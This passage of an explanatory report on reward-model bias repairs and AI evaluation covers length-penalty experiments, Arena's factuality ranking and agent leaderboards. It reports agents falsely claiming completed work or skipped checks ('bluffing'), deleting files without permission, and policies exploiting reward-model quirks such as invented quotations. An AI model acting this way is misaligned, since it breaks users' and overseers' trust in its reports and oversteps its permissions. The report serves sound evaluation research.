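| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence and correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

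The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens and left MMLU unchanged, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have judged it a success. But TriviaQA accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.41, confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without a penalty had not changed any of these three, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy abandoned a correct answer under pressure, showed no clear trend.

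The gap between average confidence and accuracy widened by 19 points, and lower accuracy accounted for 15 of them. Accuracy at λ = 8 varied a good deal across the four seeds, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.52, but this is still below the interval for unpenalized training, 0.53 to 0.58.

The experiment may be better evidence about excessive penalties than about removing a bias. Without a penalty, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, so there was little growth to correct. At λ = 4, length returned to about its starting point, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish from chance. Clear harm appeared at λ = 8, which made answers shorter than the original model's. Lamparth and colleagues consider λ = 4 an intermediate stage of the same effect and attribute the uncertainty to the small number of seeds.

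It is also unclear how the penalty reduced accuracy. The proposed explanation is that it discouraged hedging, which already lowers reward model scores. However, Lamparth and colleagues did not measure hedging or test whether confidence influenced the reward more after the penalty. They also did not count refusals, which could lower accuracy without any false statement, although they argue that refusals are an unlikely cause.

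The reward model had other weaknesses that a policy could exploit. Lamparth and colleagues cite a separate audit of it in which 10 of 17 tested features raised the reward even though an LLM judge preferred responses without them. These 10 included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

These results come from one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and a single LLM judge graded the trivia answers. Lamparth and colleagues didn't have people or an LLM judge compare the trained policies' answers in pairs, so it is unknown whether a preference leaderboard would have shown the loss of accuracy.

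### Why a fixed set of answers can't certify a repair

Developers usually test a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no such test can show in general whether a repair has removed a bias, replaced it with another, or overcorrected. This holds even if the test includes the true quality of every answer.

Their proof uses an example simple enough to follow with the formula above. Suppose the reward adds length, confidence and quality with equal weights, and the repair removes length. In the fixed collection, the three properties are unrelated. The developer then uses the repaired reward to train one of four starting models, which differ only in how length goes together with the other two properties in their own answers. With β and all standard deviations set to 1, the repair has these effects:

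| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but more confident |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the repair and the fixed collection are the same in every row, so any given test on that collection gives the same result in each row. Adding more questions or measuring more features doesn't help, because the outcome depends on correlations in answers outside the collection. In the original proof, confidence falls in the two middle rows. The table reverses that correlation to match the trivia experiment, and the argument works either way.

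The proof shows that such cases exist, not that they are typical. Fixed tests give some information about training. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues with ten reward models, in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with those of PPO. The theorem also has an exception. If the test answers come from the starting model and β is known, a developer can reweight them to predict the effect of training. The prediction becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the starting model rarely writes.

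Accuracy tests also miss changes in the scale of the rewards. If a repair halves every reward, the reward model still ranks every pair of answers the same way, but the policy trains as if β had doubled. In the Gaussian model, this halves every shift. A repair can therefore seem to reduce a bias when it has only weakened the reward's overall effect on training, which is why Lamparth and colleagues ask developers to report the spread of rewards before and after the repair.

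A second theorem shows that a developer can tell the outcomes apart by comparing answers from policies trained with and without the repair, provided that the comparison covers true quality and every other unwanted feature. This is nearly true by definition, since the outcomes are defined by those changes. The comparison is hard to make in practice because nobody has a direct measure of true quality for most open-ended answers. Arena and length-controlled AlpacaEval evaluate the trained policy's own answers, but they measure preference without tracking changes in features such as confidence. If voters like a confident tone, a repair that makes answers shorter but more confident could raise the score.

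### Checking repairs on the answers a policy chooses from

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two published fixes by having reward models choose among 64 answers to each prompt. The first was the direction-removal method of Fein and colleagues. Lamparth and Fein worked on both papers, so this was partly a test of their own method. The second was a calibration method by Huang and colleagues, which fits a curve relating reward to length across a whole collection of answers and subtracts that curve from the reward.

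As intended, the calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length across all AlpacaEval answers, from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the only answers that selection compares, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Accuracy on math problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9% with AllenAI-Llama-8B as the reward model and changed by less than a percentage point with the other four.

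Removing the length direction worked better. It reduced the correlation within prompts to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate against the unrepaired version was 51.5% to 54.4% for four of the five reward models, but only 46.2% for the fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B. These results show that a repair can pass its own check and still fail in the comparisons that matter. They support the theorem less directly, because a fixed test that compared answers within prompts could have exposed the problem with the calibration.

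### What published repairs have reported

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none had enough evidence to confirm success. Five, including the two that the team re-tested, showed a loss of quality in at least one setting. Twelve others reported improvements in the trained policy's answers but didn't track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen didn't measure or isolate the repair's effect on the quality of a policy's answers. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence.

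That finding reflects missing evidence and does not prove that the repairs fail. Several had large measured benefits. A form of counterfactual augmentation by Kim and colleagues raised a policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 19.0% to 37.2% with shorter answers. Huang and colleagues' calibration raised length-controlled win rates by about 7 to 9.5 points when they used it for DPO, despite its uneven results in the re-test. The survey's standard for a clean success is also strict, because any detectable change in another unwanted feature counts as redirection. A repair that reduced sycophancy along with length would not qualify.

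Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repaired reward with best-of-N selection or a short training run, on at least two different starting models, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. This test can rule out a new bias replacing the old one only among the features it measures, so a policy could pass and still have learned to add invented quotations.

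How quality is measured matters as much as the list. Most of the improvements in the survey are win rates from LLM judges, and a few come from human raters, who may prefer the same answers that the repaired reward scores highly. The loss was visible in the length-penalty experiment because TriviaQA has known answers.

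## What evaluations that do not rely on preference show

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key, unlike those in TriviaQA. In July 2026, Arena began measuring accuracy in ordinary conversations by checking the factual claims in answers that people had already voted on. It combines the results with the votes in an alternative ranking for its text and search leaderboards. Visitors see the ordinary ranking unless they switch to the factuality version.

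### How the factuality ranking works

Arena picks battles at random and splits each answer into single claims. It keeps only objective, unambiguous claims that a web search could settle, such as "the current US president is 82 years old." It excludes opinions, such as "the president is doing a good job," and details about characters in stories. AI agents that search the web for evidence then estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena calibrates these estimates against claims with verified labels, so that claims rated 80% likely should be true about 80% of the time.

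The answer whose claims have the higher average probability wins the factuality comparison, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win:

factuality outcome for A = sigmoid((p_A − p_B)/T)

Here p_A and p_B are the two averages. Arena sets the constant T so that these outcomes vary as much as human votes do. A composite Bradley-Terry model then finds one score per model by minimizing

loss = (1 − f) · L_votes + f · L_factuality + a small penalty on large scores

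L_votes is the usual loss on the votes, L_factuality is the same loss on the factuality outcomes, and f is the factuality weight, 25% by default. Each loss is presumably averaged over its own battles, because in a plain sum the votes would heavily outweigh the far fewer audited battles.

In the bread dough example, suppose the voter picks the 400-word answer. Nine of its ten checkable claims have a probability of 0.95 and the tenth, a mistake, has 0.05, so the average is 0.86. The 60-word answer's two claims average 0.96. With an invented T of 0.1, the factuality outcome for the long answer is sigmoid(−1), or 0.27. Because the loss is linear in the outcome, if both terms count the battle equally, the battle enters the fit as a single result of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.27 = 0.82 in favor of the long answer.

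| Checkable claims | Factuality outcome for the long answer | Combined with a vote for the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers make some; the short one's are more accurate | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Only the long answer makes some, and they are true overall | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Only the long answer makes some, and they are false overall | 0 | 0.75 |
| Neither answer makes any | None | 1, from the vote alone |

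An answer with no checkable claims never loses a factuality comparison. Arena designed the rule to penalize confident misstatements, not a lack of claims, and it relies on voters to mark down models that avoid saying anything useful.

With a 25% weight on factuality, votes still make up three-quarters of the score. A model that wins more than two-thirds of the votes against another stays ahead even if it loses every factuality comparison, because three-quarters of two-thirds is half. In the worked case with two features, the trained model won about 68% of random pairs, so this ranking would still have put it ahead of the slightly better model it started from. The weight matters more between leading models, where the gaps are smaller. For example, a model with 55% of the votes only ties if its factuality outcomes average 0.35.

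### What the audit found

By its launch, the audit had covered more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and more than 700,000 from about 40,000 search battles. At least one answer made a checkable claim in 76% of the text battles and 88% of the search battles. Text answers averaged 5 claims, 87% of them true, and search answers averaged nearly 10, 89% of them true. The checkers found about two false claims for every three text answers and about one per search answer. Models were most accurate on mathematics and least accurate on legal and government questions.

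Preference and factuality had only a weak positive correlation across models, and Arena describes the two signals as largely unrelated. Most of the top models by preference lost points as the factuality weight rose. A weak correlation is enough to produce this drop, so it does not by itself show a trade-off between pleasing people and being accurate. If the correlation were 0.2, a model two standard deviations above average in preference would be expected to be only 0.4 standard deviations above average in factuality. It would lose points as the weight shifted to factuality, even if nothing that made it popular had made it less accurate.

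The differences between developers are more informative.

| Developer | Effect of a higher factuality weight | Factuality of successive models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Scores rise or stay level | Steady improvement |
| SpaceXAI | Scores rise or stay level | Large drop with Grok 4.1, then recovery |
| Anthropic | Scores fall or stay level | Roughly level over the past year |
| Google | Scores fall or stay level | Level or falling; Gemini 2.5 still the most factual series |
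| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 falls heavily | Large improvement over Muse Spark, but still behind |
| Baidu | Ernie 5.1 falls heavily | Not reported |

Most open models also fell, with exceptions from Mistral and Tencent. The results cover models available in July 2026, before GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so they do not show which developer's current models are most accurate.

Preference scores rose at nearly every developer, but only OpenAI's factuality improved steadily as well. Among Claude Opus models, for example, the version from November 2025 remained the most factual until version 4.8. A shared blind spot would produce this pattern, because developers would keep improving what voters notice while accuracy stayed the same. But the models may have improved in important ways unrelated to facts, such as following instructions. Newer models may also make more specific claims, which are easier to get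 wrong, and the ranking does not adjust for difficulty.

### Where the factuality ranking can go wrong

The checking is automatic, and Arena's launch post gives no error rate. Random mistakes by the search agents, like random votes, would mainly narrow the gaps between models. Systematic mistakes are more serious. If many websites repeat an error, a model may learn it in training and a search agent may then confirm it. Calibration corrects average confidence but cannot show which claims the agents have misjudged.

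The checkers can also be stricter than users want. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) calls the verification "very pedantic" and warns that it may not match what is most useful to people. An answer that rounds a figure for readability could therefore score lower than one that gives the exact number.

Averaging treats every claim as equally important. Suppose an answer about a medicine makes five claims and gets the dose wrong. If the other four are certainly true, the average is 0.8. Adding five true but trivial claims raises it to 0.9, although the dose is still wrong. A developer could use such padding to improve a model's factuality score, and voters who like longer answers might also reward it.

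Some false statements are outside the audit's scope. A model that writes "I ran all tests and they passed" without running any has misled the user, but a web search cannot show this. Arena calls this hallucination, which it describes as broader than factuality and harder to measure.

Arena also sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, and it chose the weight, the rules for silence and the checkers. A different weight would reorder the models, and no data can determine which weight is right. Arena has published a sample of the claims and curves showing how scores change with the weight, but outside researchers would need the verdicts on a large share of the claims to check the ranking properly.

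### Whether a taste for style is a mistake

Arena argues that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", since an answer has to communicate well to be useful. It worries more that a polished answer can hide errors. Style control addresses this indirectly, by discounting features such as length, while the factuality ranking measures the errors themselves.

Checking the claims avoids the risk of penalizing justified confidence, but it detects fewer kinds of problems. Flattery, padding and bad advice often contain no false claim, so a model could get worse in all of these ways without scoring lower on factuality.

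There is a good case for treating preference as a target in its own right. Someone who asks for a wedding toast knows better than any benchmark which draft suits the couple. Users also react to qualities that nobody thought to test. Accuracy alone would be a poor target because, as Arena points out, the easiest way to avoid being wrong is to make no claims. Arena adds that, unless the stakes are extremely high, people would prefer a much more informative answer that is 90% true to a short, fully accurate one.

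The case for deferring to votes is weaker when voters cannot see something that matters to them. A useful test is whether they would choose the same answer after learning what a careful check of both had found. Someone who chose a reply for its warmth probably would, but someone who chose a confident answer about taxes probably would not after learning that it gave the wrong filing deadline. Correcting the tax vote does not override the voter's preference, because the vote did not express what the voter wanted.

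In its post on automated voting, Arena calls human preferences "a moving target" and says that users' idea of a good answer shifts with their expectations. Voters may tire of a style once every model has it, which would let a live ranking correct itself in a way that a fixed benchmark cannot. However, LMArena found that the weights on length and formatting were fairly stable between 2024 and 2025, and changing tastes would not correct errors that voters fail to notice.

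### Comparisons with benchmarks

Arena's rankings also differ from those of tests that don't use its votes. The index published in October by Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. The general category includes separate scores for accuracy and for not making things up. About 60% of the index relies on private test sets or held-out answers, which developers cannot easily train on. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50, but it was second on Arena's text leaderboard on 22 November, even though several newer models had come out since October.

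The mix of tasks could explain much of this difference, because the index emphasizes long professional and scientific tasks, while Arena's text voters mostly judge conversation. Both results can be right, since a model can be better at conversation and worse at research. Still, the difference suggests that a high text rank is not a reliable sign of general ability. In an older comparison, Feuer and colleagues also found only moderate agreement between Arena and benchmarks with known answers.

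Votes that disagree with a benchmark are not always wrong. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people compared agents that operate a computer, such as by clicking through several applications to complete a task. The 2,201 votes on 12 agents reversed some of the rankings from fixed benchmarks. But people's choices depended mainly on whether the agent had done the task correctly. When two agents had completed about the same amount of the task, people favored the one that interacted with them and corrected its own mistakes.

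These votes may be better informed than votes on text because people can often see whether the agent changed the right setting or put the right number in a spreadsheet. Human judgment in this setting added information about correctness rather than just substituting taste for it. *Computer Agent Arena* also identified failures that the fixed benchmarks did not measure, including loss of memory over long tasks and errors in small, precise actions.

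### Signals from agents at work

In June 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard for agents that does not use pairwise votes. For each session, Arena randomly selects the model that will run the agent, records what happens, and compares the average outcome with what a random choice of model would give. Random assignment prevents a model from gaining an advantage because its users happened to bring easier work. The first version averaged five signals:

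| Signal | What it recorded | Source of the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Final approval or disapproval of a task | User's button clicks |
| Praise or complaint | Whether praise outnumbered complaints | User's messages |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted a correction | User's reaction |
| Bash recovery | Commands needed to recover from an error | Computer's response |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that does not exist | Computer's response |

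Three of the five signals, and so 60% of the original score, depended on users' reactions. These reactions are better evidence than a vote between two texts if users have tried the result, but they can share a blind spot with training. Arena found that agents occasionally present a job as complete when they have left part of it undone, which it calls bluffing. If a user approves such work without noticing, the model gets credit for success.

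Arena later revised two of the signals. The old steerability score only measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a correction, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass. Arena says that since 30 September the score has covered every turn that can be judged, so it also rewards getting things right the first time. The old bash score ignored sessions without errors, while the new one counts failures per command, identified by an LLM judge instead of fixed rules.

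Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for 22 November combines data on task completion, praise and complaints, steerability and bash reliability from more than a million sessions. These signals can produce quite different rankings.

| Model | Coding Index | Task completion alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | 1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,380 | 1,334 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) | 1,329 | 1,346 |
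| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,291 | 1,293 |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index by 107 points, but on task completion it is 8 points behind the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its lead must therefore come from the other signals, which include both users' praise and command errors. Gemini 4 Carbon, which was first on the text leaderboard that day, is seventh on the index, 196 points behind the leader.

Arena's Alignment Index, launched on 8 October, concentrates on failures that users may not notice, including unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions and found that newer generations did better, but leading models still sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had skipped. An agent's command log can expose such false claims even if the user was satisfied.

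Detecting such failures still takes judgment, because a log can show that a file was deleted, but deciding whether the user had permitted it means interpreting the conversation. With 90,000 sessions, a language model almost certainly makes most of these decisions, so its mistakes could affect the index. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were among the highest-scoring models, and they also did well on the broader agent leaderboard. Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks* lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 13.72% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 20.35%. A model can therefore earn users' approval and also avoid these failures.

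### Judging an application by using it

An agent can also test a finished product. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at Arena, had AI agents operate generated websites and games by clicking, typing and scrolling. A judge then assessed each product from a recording of the session, usually together with the code. Operating a product can expose faults that are hard to find by reading its code, such as a game that freezes between scenes.

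The recordings slightly improved predictions of human votes. On 6,858 comparisons from Arena's coding site, where users had tried both websites before voting, Gemini 3 Flash predicted 65.6% of the votes from code alone and 69.1% with recordings. GPT-5.6 Luna's predictions did not improve. A reward model trained only on recordings was right 69.0% of the time, compared with 69.7% for one trained on the full code.

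The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, to build websites. They used an interaction-only reward model, which received the recordings but not the code. This reward model had been trained on 20,160 human preference comparisons from Arena, so the training signal still depended on the voters' tastes.

The reported gain of 50 Arena points was also estimated without live votes. An LLM judge with a written rubric, calibrated to Arena's data and leaderboard, compared the trained model's websites with the original model's. The win rate rose by 6.72 percentage points. Chi and colleagues estimate that this is worth more than 50 points, though Arena's usual formula converts a 56.72% win rate to about 47. The reward and the evaluation therefore both drew on Arena's voters, so a taste that these voters share could have influenced both.

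Code length and build failures provide more independent evidence because measuring them doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a website's design. The model trained on recordings wrote 35.7% less code than the model trained on a code-only reward, and its websites failed to build 11.5% of the time, compared with 18.7% for the other model. Both training runs penalized failed builds, so that penalty alone does not explain the difference in failure rates. However, the overall quality of the two models' websites was comparable, and the researchers report only one training run for each reward.

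Chi and colleagues also tested whether agents could check specific requirements, such as that a player can stand on a platform. They collected 412 requirements for 222 versions of games, mostly by turning users' complaints into statements that a person could verify. These labels depend on what users noticed, but not on which game they preferred. With the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judges that played the games identified 71.1% of the broken requirements, compared with 63.0% for judges that only read the code. For working requirements, the figures were 92.1% and 91.0%. The published overall accuracies, 81.6% and 77.0%, weight the broken and working groups equally. Because 323 of the 412 requirements were broken, the judges were correct on a smaller share of all requirements, about 76% and 69%.

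Letting a judge operate an application does not guarantee a better verdict. Li et al. (2026) found in *WebDevJudge* a significant gap between LLM judges and human experts in evaluating websites. The judges sometimes failed to recognize that two different designs did the same job. Chi and colleagues note that, in the same study, an agent that tested the websites did worse than the best judges using static evidence because it made mistakes in planning and carrying out its tests.

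Better testing helped agents repair their own work. Chi and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the games with broken requirements and five attempts to fix them. It repaired 75.5% of the requirements when it could play the games between attempts, and 55.4% when it could only read the code. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol judged which repairs had worked. Playing the games still led to more successful repairs when Sol judged from the code alone, so the advantage did not depend on the judge playing them too. Models that could play the games also overestimated their own success less.
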